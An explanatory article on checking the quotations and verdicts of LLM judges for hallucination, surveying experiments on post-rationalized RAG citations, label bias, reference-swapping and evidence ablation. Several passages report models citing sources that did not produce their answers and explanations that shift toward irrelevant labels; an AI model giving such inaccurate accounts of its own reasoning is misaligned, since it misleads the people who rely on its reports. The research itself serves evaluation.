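A model can run the sufficiency test fairly well. On 70 cases, the model agreed with two human raters (Cohen's kappa of 0.86 and 0.81) about as closely as the raters agreed with each other (0.85). Both raters were among the paper's authors, though they didn't see the model's labels.

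### Testing whether the excerpt mattered

Reading the explanation can't settle the influence test, because the explanation looks the same whether the test is passed or failed. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that fact. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then searched for a document that agreed. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalization.

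Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured it with an experiment adapted from that paper. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered questions from five retrieved passages and cited one passage for each sentence. The researchers then copied four words of the answer into a passage the model had not cited and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker, citing an article about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, even though the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

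To find the effect of the planted words, they subtract the share of cases in which the model cites the passage without them:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{no words planted})$$

The effect was 9 to 15 percentage points on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 3 points on a set based on web pages. In one variant, the words were planted in a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer 100% of the time without the planted words and 79% to 90% of the time with them. Subtracting the first figure from the second prevents the serious mistake of reading the second as widespread post-rationalization. Wallat and colleagues had reported post-rationalization in up to 57% of citations, using a much larger model and without such a subtraction.

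A similar experiment would work on a judge. If the 30-day sentence is deleted from the policy, the judge's verdict on the 60-day claim should change from contradicted to unsupported. If the verdict stays the same, something other than the sentence produced it, most likely stored knowledge. A single run proves little, because a model can give different verdicts on identical requests, as Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) saw in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* The experiment therefore needs many answers, and its result describes the judge's general behaviour rather than any one explanation.

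### An absence has nothing to quote

A judge can quote the refund rule to show that the refund claim is supported, and the 30-day rule to show that the 60-day claim is contradicted. It has nothing to quote against the claim that return shipping is free, which is unsupported because the policy doesn't mention shipping costs. A reader can quickly confirm this when the policy has two sentences, but with a long document the reader must either trust the judge or repeat its search. A judge that overlooked a relevant passage gives the same explanation as one that searched carefully and found nothing.

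The judge can instead quote the nearest passage, as the looser FACTS form requires. For the shipping claim, this might be the refund rule. The excerpt passes the existence test and gives some idea of where the judge looked. If the judge quoted the section on refunds when the document has a section on postage, the search probably failed. But even when the quoted passage is close to the claim, the document may contain a better one.

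Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, has its judge fill in a form listing disagreements between the answer and the reference, as Biswas and Vernier describe in *Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge*. For each disagreement, the judge quotes both texts, then classifies the disagreement as a contradiction or an unsupported claim. It can also withdraw the objection if the two quotations agree. The excerpt from the answer is useful even when the reference contains nothing relevant to quote, because a program can confirm that the answer contains the claim the judge objects to. But a grounded verdict now comes with no excerpts, since the judge shows agreement only by searching for disagreements and finding none.

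With GPT-4o as the judge, Datadog's method missed 17% of the hallucinated answers in RAGTruth, a dataset labelled by people, and 21% of its flags were wrong. A simpler prompt from Patronus AI missed 32% with the same model, but fewer than 10% of its flags were wrong. On HaluBench, where a model made the hallucinated answers by altering correct ones, the simpler prompt did slightly better on both measures. Datadog's method also lets the judge reason freely before a second call fills in the form, and it refers to the reference as "expert advice", so these results don't isolate the effect of the quotations.

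A judge can also record its search by listing what it looked for and which passages it read. A program can then check that the list covers the whole reference section, but not that the judge read every passage properly. Such a record can also mislead whoever reads it next, including another model. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested judges that decide whether a cited document is still in force, using a publisher's record of which documents have replaced which. When the researchers removed some replacements from the record, the judges caught markedly fewer outdated citations than they did from the texts alone, even when the entry contained only the true statement that the record listed no replacement. The judges had treated an empty entry as evidence that no replacement existed. When the researchers marked the record as unverified or incomplete, three of the four judges performed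 much as they had with only the texts and raised the same kind of false alarms. A search record should therefore include its limits, such as "read the first five results of 40".

The most convincing way to check that a passage is missing from the reference is probably to run a second search that tries to find it. The clinical study did something similar when a model looked for new excerpts for claims with incomplete support, and it found full evidence for 316 of Claude Opus 5's claims. A person can read any passage the second search finds and decide whether the first search was wrong. If the second search finds nothing, the absence is more credible but still unproven, particularly if the same model ran both searches.

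### When a missing quotation changes the verdict

Some systems use a program to enforce quotations, which can make it hard to tell whether evidence is missing or the judge filled in the form badly. In the fact-checker that Pavlíček and colleagues studied, the judge gives an overall verdict and marks each passage as supporting or refuting the claim. A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" stands only if the judge has marked at least one passage the same way with a confidence of 0.6 or higher. Otherwise, the program changes the verdict to "not enough information".

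One claim in the test was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to their country's prosperity. The judge had the sentence that refutes this, marked it as refuting and concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported" as its verdict. The program found no supporting passage, so it changed the verdict to "not enough information", even though the refuting sentence was in the prompt.

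This kind of failure was common. With the simplest search method and reference collections small enough to search easily, the system wrongly reported a lack of information for 34 claims, although the prompt contained the complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge itself chose "not enough information" in 15 of these 33 cases, and the program imposed it in the other 18. On AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims, the program's rules lowered accuracy by six percentage points, to 65%.

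The rules are a reasonable way to flag possible errors. The Labor Day verdict was wrong before the program changed it, and the mismatch between the verdict and the marked passage was a good sign of a problem. But the program should have returned the case to the judge or reported an error. "Unsupported" should mean that the judge looked for evidence and found none, and a failed quotation check doesn't establish that.

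### MLflow: a separate verdict for each search

MLflow is an open-source toolkit for testing and monitoring AI applications. It logs each run, including any document searches. MLflow's *RetrievalGroundedness judge* reads the answer and the documents from a search, then returns "yes" if the answer is grounded in them and "no" if it contains hallucinations. It also writes a rationale that lists supported and unsupported statements and quotes passages that support or contradict them.

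In a sample from Microsoft's documentation, the question is what the capital of France is, the answer is "Paris", and the only document reads "Paris is the capital of France." The judge answers "yes" and quotes that sentence in its rationale. The excerpt is in the document, is relevant and is sufficient to support the answer. As with Berlin, we don't know whether it influenced the verdict, because any language model would accept this answer without a document. The rationale also wrongly describes the response, rather than the user, as asking the question, a small mistake that no check of the excerpt would catch.

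In another example from Microsoft, the answer adds that Paris has 10 million people, and the document again contains only the sentence about the capital. The judge returns "no". It can identify the population claim as unsupported, but it has nothing to quote because the document doesn't mention population.

The excerpts sit inside ordinary prose, which makes the existence test harder to automate. In the short rationale about Paris, the question, the answer and the sentence from the document are all in quotation marks, so a program has to work out which of them should match the reference. The Datadog form avoids this problem by giving each excerpt its own field.

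When an application searches more than once, MLflow's judge checks the answer against each set of results separately. Suppose the shop's assistant runs two searches. One finds the returns policy, and the other finds a shipping page that promises free return shipping. The assistant then tells the customer that refunds go to the original card and return shipping is free.

| Claim in the answer | Checked against the returns policy | Checked against the shipping page |
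|---|---|---|
| Refunds go to the original card | Supported | Unsupported |
| Return shipping is free | Unsupported | Supported |
| Verdict on the whole answer | No | No |

Each "no" is correct for its own search results, but the two pages together support the whole answer. A team that treats any "no" as a hallucination would get a false alarm. Accepting answers with at least one "yes" wouldn't help, because this answer has none. The team would need a verdict on each claim from each search, so it could accept any claim that at least one search supported. The rationales contain this information, but the yes-or-no values don't.

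Separate verdicts for each search help to trace a problem. If one search finds an old policy with a 60-day limit and another finds the current policy with a 30-day limit, the two verdicts on a 60-day answer will differ, which will alert the team to the outdated page. A judge that reads both pages together might quote the old one and pass the answer. The choice makes no difference for an application that runs only one search per answer.

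### REC: ratings with citations attached

Hsu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rate, Explain and Cite (REC)*, trained three judges to attach citations to their explanations. The judges, adapted from open Meta and Mistral models, are now old, but the paper is still useful because it compares judges' excerpts with ones that people chose.

A REC judge fills in a form with a yes-or-no rating, a paragraph of feedback, and a list of statements from the feedback, each with copied excerpts. It gives the rating first, so the excerpts can only document a decision it has already made.

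About 11,000 of the roughly 140,000 training examples taught the models to cite. Another language model generated the citation data, and a program discarded examples whose excerpts were not word-for-word copies. This applies the existence test to the training data, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained judge will copy accurately. In the paper's printed example, the judge's raw output quotes a shop assistant saying that gift wrapping "cost $4.99 per item", while the version formatted for readers has "costs". The difference is probably a slip in preparing the paper, but an exact comparison would reject one of the two.

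The same example shows that praise can be as hard to document as an unsupported claim. The judge's feedback is that a summary of a customer conversation covers all the key points, and its excerpts include the customer's question about gift wrapping and the assistant's reply. These excerpts show that the points came up in the conversation, but not that the summary left nothing out. To show that, the judge would have to list every key point and match each one to the summary.

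To measure the quality of citations, Hsu and colleagues had Mistral-7B summarise 50 customer-service conversations and had several judges rate the summaries. Machine-learning experts, two for each judge, marked its ratings and explanations as right or wrong. If an explanation was right, they copied out the sentences they would have cited for it. The citation score is the F1 between the judge's excerpts and the sentences that both experts had chosen. These are the results for faithfulness, meaning whether the conversation supports the summary:

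| Judge | Rating accuracy | Explanation accuracy | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| REC-70B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

The judges' ratings were almost equally accurate, but their citation scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.63. Finding the evidence for a verdict was evidently much harder than getting the verdict right. Training helped, since REC-70B scored well above Llama-3.1-70B, the model it was built from, though only slightly above Claude 3 Opus.

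The high rating accuracies are weak evidence that any of these models would catch hallucinations. If only two of the 50 summaries were unfaithful, a judge that approved all 50 would score 0.96. Without the actual number of unfaithful summaries, nobody can calculate the miss and false-alarm rates.

The citation scores, by contrast, may be too harsh. If two sentences in a conversation each establish the same point and both experts copied the first, a judge that cites the second gets no credit. The score therefore measures agreement about which passage is relevant, and only indirectly whether the cited passage is sufficient evidence. Hsu and colleagues left coherence out of this test because they found it hard to define what a judge should cite for a coherent text. They note that citations make more sense when part of the text is incoherent and the judge can point to it.

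REC-70B also outscored Llama-3.1-70B by 2 to 19 points on four groups of tests in which judges decided whether a document supports a claim. But the judges in those tests answered only yes or no, and more than 90% of REC's training examples did not involve citation, so better citing may not explain the better verdicts.

### Copying, paraphrase and inference

How much evidence an excerpt must contain depends on what counts as support. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, argue that the single label "supported" covers very different uses of a source. In one of their examples, a company report gives total revenue as $847.2 million. An assistant could copy the figure, round it to "over $847 million", or call it "revenue", which assumes that the user meant total revenue. If the user asks whether the company is doing well, no sentence in the report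 answers this directly, and the assistant must decide what "well" means.

They propose a taxonomy of support that might include quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction and support that depends on an assumption. The returns policy can supply an example of each:

| Type of support | Claim based on the returns policy | What the reader has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | "You can return items within 30 days" | Nothing further |
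| Paraphrase | The return window is 30 days | The two wordings mean the same |
| Deduction | A return on day 45 is too late | 45 is more than 30 |
| Assumption | Gift-card purchases go back on the gift card | "Original card" includes gift cards |
| Induction | The shop makes returns easy | Two rules are typical of how it treats customers |

A judge could attach a genuine, relevant excerpt to every row, and the gift-card claim might still be wrong. A customer could also reasonably dispute the claim that returns are easy. If the judge labels all five claims "supported", a reviewer can't tell from the labels which ones need attention.

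Background knowledge makes the boundary harder to draw. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a model claimed that high-intensity doses of two statins lower LDL cholesterol by at least 50%. Its excerpt mentioned "high-intensity LDL-C reductions" but no percentage or dose. Doctors define high-intensity statin treatment as lowering LDL by about half or more, so a cardiologist might accept the percentage, though not the doses, from the excerpt alone. The judge marked the claim only partially supported, which is right for a reader who lacks that knowledge. Other claims looked like paraphrases but went further than the guideline, for example by turning "should" into "must" or applying advice for diabetic patients to everyone.

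Sarkar and colleagues have proposed this taxonomy but have not yet tested whether people can apply it consistently. They warn that the assumption category could grow without limit, because almost any inference depends on some unstated premise. Even a rough version could save reviewers time, because a program can confirm claims labelled as quotations while people examine the inferences.

### The label experiment

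In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) changed information that should have been irrelevant and measured how much the judges' verdicts and explanations shifted. The judges chose the better of two summaries, so the results bear only indirectly on hallucination detection.

Five small open models acted as judges, comparing pairs of summaries of documents from fields such as business and science. In most experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. When two people compared the summaries of 100 documents, one rated 94 of the pairs as ties and the other 92. A good judge should therefore have declared a tie nearly every time.

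Each judge saw the pairs without labels, then with labels attributing summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to an older summarising program. The paper calls these the true labels, although in the main experiments a language model had written both summaries. In a third condition the researchers swapped the labels, and in a fourth they replaced them with credible-looking but irrelevant badges. The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each judge preferred summary 1 when asked for a direct verdict and a brief explanation.

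| Judge | No labels | "True" labels | Swapped labels | Irrelevant badges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

In all other cases the judges preferred summary 2. They never declared a tie, although the printed prompt allowed it.

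Without labels, the judges' choices were close to chance. With labels, three of the five preferred summary 1 every time. All five still preferred summary 1 when the labels were swapped, so they were not simply favouring whichever summary carried the language-model label. The presence of labels seems to have pushed them towards summary 1, but the cause is unclear. Tapwal and colleagues randomised the order of presentation, so a preference for the first summary shown should not explain it.

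The effect nearly vanished when the two summaries were identical except for their labels, with the judges declaring ties in 976 to 987 of 1,000 cases. So the labels mattered when the texts differed slightly and the judge had to decide whether the differences were important. A hallucination judge has to make similar decisions whenever an answer paraphrases its reference.

Tapwal and colleagues also compared explanations in cases where the labels had not changed the verdict. They converted each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the distance between embeddings on a scale from 0 to 1. They report distances of about 0.75 to 0.81, which would mean that the judges had almost completely rewritten their explanations. That is hard to believe, because by the paper's formula

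$$\text{distance} = \frac{1 - \cos(x, y)}{2} = 0.75 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \cos(x, y) = -0.5$$

and a cosine of −0.5 means that the two embeddings point in largely opposite directions. Two explanations of the same choice would hardly ever differ that much. The reported figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which the paper also defines.

Another of their measures, which is easier to interpret, compares the wording of each explanation with descriptions of the labels on display. About 43% of Mistral's explanations and 25% to 35% of Llama's leaned towards the label, compared with no more than about 10% for the other three judges. An explanation can therefore reflect irrelevant information even when the verdict stays the same, though this depends heavily on the model.

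### Fixing the evidence before the score

Tapwal and colleagues propose a remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, that splits the judgement into three steps. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the document or the summaries as evidence, without giving a score or a verdict. It is not allowed to change these notes later. It then scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes. Finally, it adds up the scores and writes a one-sentence justification that refers to the notes.

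With this method, the judges declared ties in 824 to 937 of 1,000 cases without labels. Adding any labels or badges changed a judge's tie count by at most 14. In another test, the judges first saw swapped labels and then the "true" ones. They changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time with the direct prompt, and 5% to 22% of the time with Proof-Before-Preference.

A prompt that had the judges consider the same four criteria without first fixing the evidence gave much less protection. With it, they declared ties in 710 to 840 cases without labels but in only 76 to 215 with the "true" labels. The prompt's printed output form still puts the verdict before the explanation, which may be part of the reason.

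The method did well partly because a tie was nearly always the right answer. A judge that always declared a tie would have been perfectly stable and would have agreed with the human raters on more than 90% of the pairs. To show that a judge using the method can still recognise a better summary, the researchers would have to compare the three prompts on pairs that clearly differ in quality. They report results on such pairs but do not break them down by prompt. They also do not report checking whether the quoted evidence was genuine or sufficient. Verdicts became more stable in the experiment, but this could happen even with poor excerpts.

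A hallucination judge has no equally safe default. Labeling every doubtful claim unsupported raises its false-alarm rate, and passing them all raises its miss rate. But it could easily use the same order of steps. For each claim in the returns example, the judge would first copy every relevant passage or record that it found none. A program would then check the excerpts, and only after that would the judge choose a label. The FACTS form puts the label before the excerpt.

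Writing the evidence first allows it to influence the verdict but does not ensure that it will. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested judges on 150 claims that a benchmark labels as having conflicting evidence. Although the prompt described the "conflicting" label in detail and gave three examples of it, four individual judges returned a plain "supports" or "refutes" on 21% to 48% of the claims. A judge can back such a verdict with a genuine, relevant excerpt that seems sufficient because the explanation omits the passage on the other side.

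When Xu asked about the conflict separately, two of the judges detected it in about two thirds of these cases, so they could often detect the problem but had not accounted for it in their verdicts. Having the judges break the evidence down themselves before the verdict reduced the errors, but many remained. Part of the reduction came from the judges wrongly labelling one-sided evidence as conflicting, which they had not done before.

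## When the reference contradicts what the judge believes: the swapped-answer experiment

A language model can already answer many of the questions it grades. This usually does no harm, because its stored knowledge agrees with the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested which of the two a judge follows when they disagree. The researchers replaced the correct answers to about 3,450 questions with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade by the answer supplied. Many of the judges rejected answers that plainly matched the reference.

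### Four pairings of reference and answer

The questions came from four public sets: NQ-Open (general knowledge), PopQA (mostly "who" questions), SciQ (science) and FreshQA (facts that may change over time). For each question, the researchers kept the original answer and chose a swapped one. For example, the original answer to the question of who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup is Gianluigi Buffon, and one of the swapped answers is Jens Lehmann. GPT-4o then wrote a full-sentence version of each answer. Pairing each of the two references with each of the two full-sentence answers gives four combinations per question.

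| Reference | Answer being graded | Verdict by the reference | Verdict by stored knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | Buffon | Correct | Correct |
| Buffon | Lehmann | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Lehmann | Lehmann | Correct | Incorrect |
| Lehmann | Buffon | Incorrect | Correct |

With the original reference, a judge gets the right verdicts whether it reads the reference or ignores it, so an ordinary test can't show which it did. Swapping the reference does show this, because the two methods then always give opposite verdicts.

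Lehmann is a plausible swap, a wrong answer that GPT-5 wrote to resemble a mistake a person might make. The researchers kept a plausible swap only if none of the 13 judges, when asked, accepted it as the right answer. A random swap is the answer to another question in the same set, and it must be the same type of thing, such as a person or a number. For the question about the goalkeeping award, the random swap is Joyce John II.

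The main measure is the accuracy a judge loses when the reference changes:

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy with the original reference} - \text{accuracy with the swapped reference}$$

A judge that always followed the reference would have a gap of zero. One that ignored the reference and always graded by the true answer would fall from 100% to 0%. But a judge that rejected every answer would score 50% both times and also have a gap of zero, so the gap is hard to interpret without the two accuracies.

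### Matching answers marked wrong

The losses were largest on SciQ with random swaps. The table shows five of the judges. The last two columns apply to the swapped reference. A false alarm is a matching answer that the judge rejects, and a miss is a non-matching answer that it passes.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
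| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 86.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 85.3% | 16.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 5.6% | 25.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 52.9% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 1.2% | 8.2% |

(The reasoning version's two error rates imply an accuracy of 84.5%, slightly below the 85.2% that the paper reports.)

GPT-4o's error rates show that it reached 49.8% accuracy by rejecting almost every answer, not by guessing. It seems to have passed an answer only if the answer both matched the reference and was true, which is impossible when the reference is false. Qwen-2.5-72B came closer to ignoring the reference. It passed 77% of the answers that were true but contradicted the reference, and its accuracy was well below 50%. In use, a judge that behaved like GPT-4o would overwhelm reviewers with false alarms, while one that behaved like Qwen-2.5-72B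 would miss most hallucinations of this kind.

Plausible swaps had a smaller effect. On SciQ, GPT-4o fell from 99.1% to 77.1%, though it still rejected 39.5% of the matching answers. On the other three question sets, its gap with plausible swaps was between 8 and 13 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that random swaps conflict more strongly with the judge's prior knowledge. A judge might also treat an absurd reference as an error in the data, which would be reasonable if the prompt had not told it to grade against the reference. Real references are more often surprising than absurd, so the plausible swaps are a better guide to practice.

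### Evidence that stored knowledge is the cause

A judge could fail this test for reasons unrelated to what it knows: the altered reference might confuse it, or it might be bad at following the grading instructions. To rule this out, the researchers took the questions each judge had answered wrongly and used its wrong answer as the swapped reference. For example, GPT-4o had answered "secularism" where the original answer was "separationism". With these swaps, the gap nearly vanished on NQ-Open, so the judges could evidently grade against a wrong reference when they agreed with it.

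This result is less conclusive than it appears, because on these questions the original reference is the one that contradicts the judge. If the judges always relied on stored knowledge, their accuracy would have dropped with the original reference, making the gap negative. A gap near zero suggests that they followed both references. One likely reason is that they held these wrong answers only weakly, so strength of belief may matter more than disagreement itself.

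Two other results fit that reading. In one test, the researchers replaced people's names with very famous or very obscure ones, chosen by Wikipedia page views. The gap was much larger with famous names for every judge. A model has learned enough about Elizabeth II to rule her out as a World Cup goalkeeper, but it may have learned nothing that rules out an obscure name. The other result comes from FreshQA, which labels each question by how quickly its answer changes. The gap was small for fast-changing facts and larger for facts that never change, which are likely to have appeared many times in a model's training data.

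The researchers also read 50 cases in which GPT-4o graded correctly with the standard prompt but wrongly when it had to reason first. In all 50, GPT-4o overrode the reference with outside knowledge in its written reasoning. One question was about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the swapped reference was Bing Russell. GPT-4o noted that the reference was wrong, named Shere Khan as the right answer, and marked the answer it was grading incorrect even though it matched the reference. Because the researchers picked only cases where reasoning had led to a wrong grade, the sample shows how the error happens but not how often.

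### Prompts that helped and prompts that did not

The standard prompt, which OpenAI published for grading short factual answers, lets the judge reply with only a single letter. The researchers tried four alternatives on GPT-4o. In the first, the "direct" prompt, they warned the judge that the reference might differ from its knowledge and told it to grade only by the reference. The second included worked examples with swapped references. The third had the judge reason step by step before its verdict, and the fourth took a majority vote over several such attempts. The averages below are over the four question sets.

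| Prompt | Average gap, random swaps | Average gap, plausible swaps | SciQ gap, random swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.5 | 13.6 | 48.7 |
| Direct warning | 24.2 | 12.3 | 34.1 |
| Worked examples | 34.2 | 16.0 | 49.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 39.3 | 7.6 | 66.2 |
| Reasoning with a majority vote | 41.1 | 5.7 | 65.4 |

The warning cut the gap by about a third for random swaps but hardly changed it for plausible ones. Reasoning roughly halved the gap for plausible swaps but made it much larger for random swaps on SciQ. Perhaps reasoning helps the judge compare the two texts properly when the reference is believable, but leads it to produce arguments against the reference when it is not. As expected, voting did nothing for random swaps, because it can't correct an error that the judge makes on most attempts.

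For a judge like GPT-4o, reasoning is the better choice if references are occasionally surprising, and a direct warning is better if they may look absurd. The researchers did not test the two together or try these prompts on any other judge.

### Size, reasoning and the GPT-5 result

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater model capacity doesn't fix the fault, which they call a fundamental limitation of current judges. Their evidence supports this only for model size, measured in billions (B) of parameters, the values a model learns in training. With random swaps on SciQ, the gap grew from 42 points for Qwen-2.5-7B to 49 for the 32B version and 58 for the 72B version. Of the Llama 3.1 models, the larger did slightly better, with a gap of 41 points against 48 for the smaller.

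The conclusion doesn't hold for capability in general. GPT-5 lost 2.3 points on SciQ and no more than 2.8 in any of the eight combinations of question set and swap, while GPT-4o lost at least 8 in every one. The paper's statement that all the judges show substantial drops is wrong about GPT-5. GPT-5 wrote the plausible swaps, but it had no part in choosing the random ones, so its role can't explain its results on those.

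Training a model to reason before it answers also helped. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B had a smaller gap than the other version, which is the same size, on all four question sets. On SciQ, the gap was 14 points instead of 49. GPT-4o, by contrast, got worse on the same test when the prompt told it to reason, so training for reasoning probably does more than make a model write more before its verdict.

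Reasoning alone was not enough for the small Qwen-3-4B. Its reasoning version still lost 40 points on SciQ, compared with 44 for the ordinary version, but it made different mistakes. The ordinary version rejected 82% of the matching answers and passed only 9% of the non-matching ones, while the reasoning version rejected only 7% of the matching answers but passed 76% of the non-matching ones. The reasoning version usually accepted the swapped answer because it matched the reference, but it usually accepted the original answer too, presumably because it was true. The larger reasoning version's remaining errors were also mostly non-matching answers that it passed. These errors are harder to discover because people review flagged answers far more often than passed ones.

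### GPT-5.2 and the task it had to do

Another experiment seems to contradict the GPT-5 result. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first found which answer a model believed was right, then gave it a passage that agreed or disagreed with that answer. In one task, the model had to answer a multiple-choice question using only the passage. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible contradicting passages than with agreeing ones. They call this the largest drop among their six models, though their own results show a drop of about 46 points for Qwen2.5-14B.

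GPT-5.2's score dropped most in a task with the opposite instruction, which was to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. It scored 89.2% when the passage matched its knowledge, 71.8% when the passage was implausible, and 33.7% when the passage plausibly supported another answer. Following text it should have ignored is a serious fault in a system that may be given misleading documents, but it isn't evidence that GPT-5.2 would override a reference when used as a judge.

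The 31-point fall is more relevant, but the task was harder than grading. A judge given a short reference answer only has to decide whether another answer matches it, which it can do without considering whether either is true. In *Task Matters*, GPT-5.2 had to answer from a passage, choosing from a list that also contained the answer it believed. When models only had to copy out the relevant sentence, conflict with their beliefs made little difference. Matching two short answers is closer to copying, but checking a claim against a long document is closer to answering from a passage, so GPT-5's good result in the swapped-answer experiment may not carry over to documents.

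Sun, Bai and Dredze used GPT-4o as the judge, not GPT-5.2, and their prompt began by forbidding it to fact-check or use outside knowledge. On 50 answers, its average agreement with two people was a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the people. One question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". The answer being graded also said yes, but repeated advice from its passage to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. That verdict went against the prompt, although many people would be glad of it in a health app. Fifty answers are too few to show how common such cases are.

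### From short answers to documents

Lee and colleagues tested only question answering and do not claim that the fault extends to summaries or document checks. If it does, a judge with a source document could make two kinds of error. Suppose a hospital's new guideline halves the usual dose of a common drug. A judge that learned the old dose might flag an answer that correctly reports the new one, or pass an answer that adds a well-known side effect the guideline never mentions. The shop's returns policy carries less risk, because a model has only general expectations about such policies. These predictions are inferred from the swapped-answer experiment, but other researchers have tested parts of them with documents.

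*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) reported an early case of the second error. It asked models whether one statement followed from another, then replaced the first statement with a random one so that the second no longer followed. The models were still more likely to say that the second statement followed if they held it to be true.

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test with current methods in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. A model judges a claim against a document and cites the sentences it relied on. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again, for four rounds, so the verdict should change to "not enough information". On claims about Wikipedia articles, GPT-4o-mini kept 45% of its original accuracy after the first deletion. Some of that may be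 legitimate, because other sentences in the document could support the same verdict. But it still kept 22% after the fourth deletion, when little evidence can have remained. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite kept 25% after the first deletion and 2% after the fourth. On claims about science, climate and COVID-19, GPT-4o-mini kept only 1% to 3% after the fourth deletion, perhaps because it knew less about those subjects.

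Ordinary training made the problem much worse. A Llama model that the researchers fine-tuned on claims with complete evidence reached 96.2% accuracy on the Wikipedia claims, and kept 89% of that accuracy after all four deletions. The training claims all had evidence for or against them, so the model saw no examples of the third verdict. But it still gave the right verdict on most claims without the evidence, which it could do only from stored knowledge or clues in the claims' wording. When the researchers also trained the model on documents without the key sentences, its accuracy was almost the same, at 95.7%, but it kept less than 1% of that after the first deletion. A normal accuracy test would not have shown this difference. On the climate claims, however, the model with the added training was less accurate, at 75% compared with 84% for ordinary training.

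Judges also pass true additions in ordinary summaries. For *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025), two annotators labelled 2,044 sentences from machine-written summaries. About 9% needed a fact from outside the document to support them. For example, one article mentions that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket, and the summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament, which follows only if the reader knows that the Masters winner receives a green jacket. The judges' prompt defined a separate label for such sentences, but the judges mostly labelled them as supported by the document. Ding and colleagues suspect that the models don't detect when they are drawing on their own knowledge. If that is right, judges can't reliably apply a prompt's rule about common knowledge.

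The best evidence on the first error, flagging a faithful report of a surprising source, comes from Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. They collected true claims about events after the models' training and kept those that the models judged wrongly without evidence. When given the correct evidence, Gemini 2.5 Flash still got 73.6% of these claims wrong, GPT-4o-mini 44.0% and Llama3-8B 2.7%. These rates overstate how often a document judge would make this error, because the prompt let the models use their own knowledge and the selection left out every claim they had judged correctly without evidence. Llama's low rate may also overstate its accuracy, because all the claims were true.

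These results seem to conflict with the finding that judges follow the reference on fast-changing facts. A model may reject a report of a recent event because the report sounds unlikely, even when the model has no firm belief about the event. The large differences between models also suggest that a team can't predict how its own judge will behave from someone else's results.

Detectors built for document checking did better. *RAGognizer* (2026) compared several on passages that agreed with common knowledge and passages that contradicted it. It measured AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen grounded one. MiniCheck-7B, a model trained to check claims against documents, scored 98.1% on the passages that agreed and 95.4% on those that didn't. Four other document checkers lost between two and five points. A detector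 that judges answers mainly against the model's stored knowledge lost 12 points. But a detector that handles such conflicts well can still miss many hallucinations. On the summaries that Ding and colleagues labelled, MiniCheck-7B missed 74% of the unfaithful sentences, while GPT-5 missed 29%.

### When the reference itself is wrong

A judge can disagree with its reference because its own knowledge is out of date or because the reference is. If the only question is whether an answer is grounded, the judge should follow the reference in both cases. Sun, Shang and colleagues also gave models false evidence against claims they had judged correctly. When the models had been confident, DeepSeek-v3 kept its correct verdict 72% of the time and Llama3-8B only 30%. They count DeepSeek's resistance as a strength, which is right for a fact-checker, but in a groundedness judge it would be the same fault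 that the swapped answers exposed.

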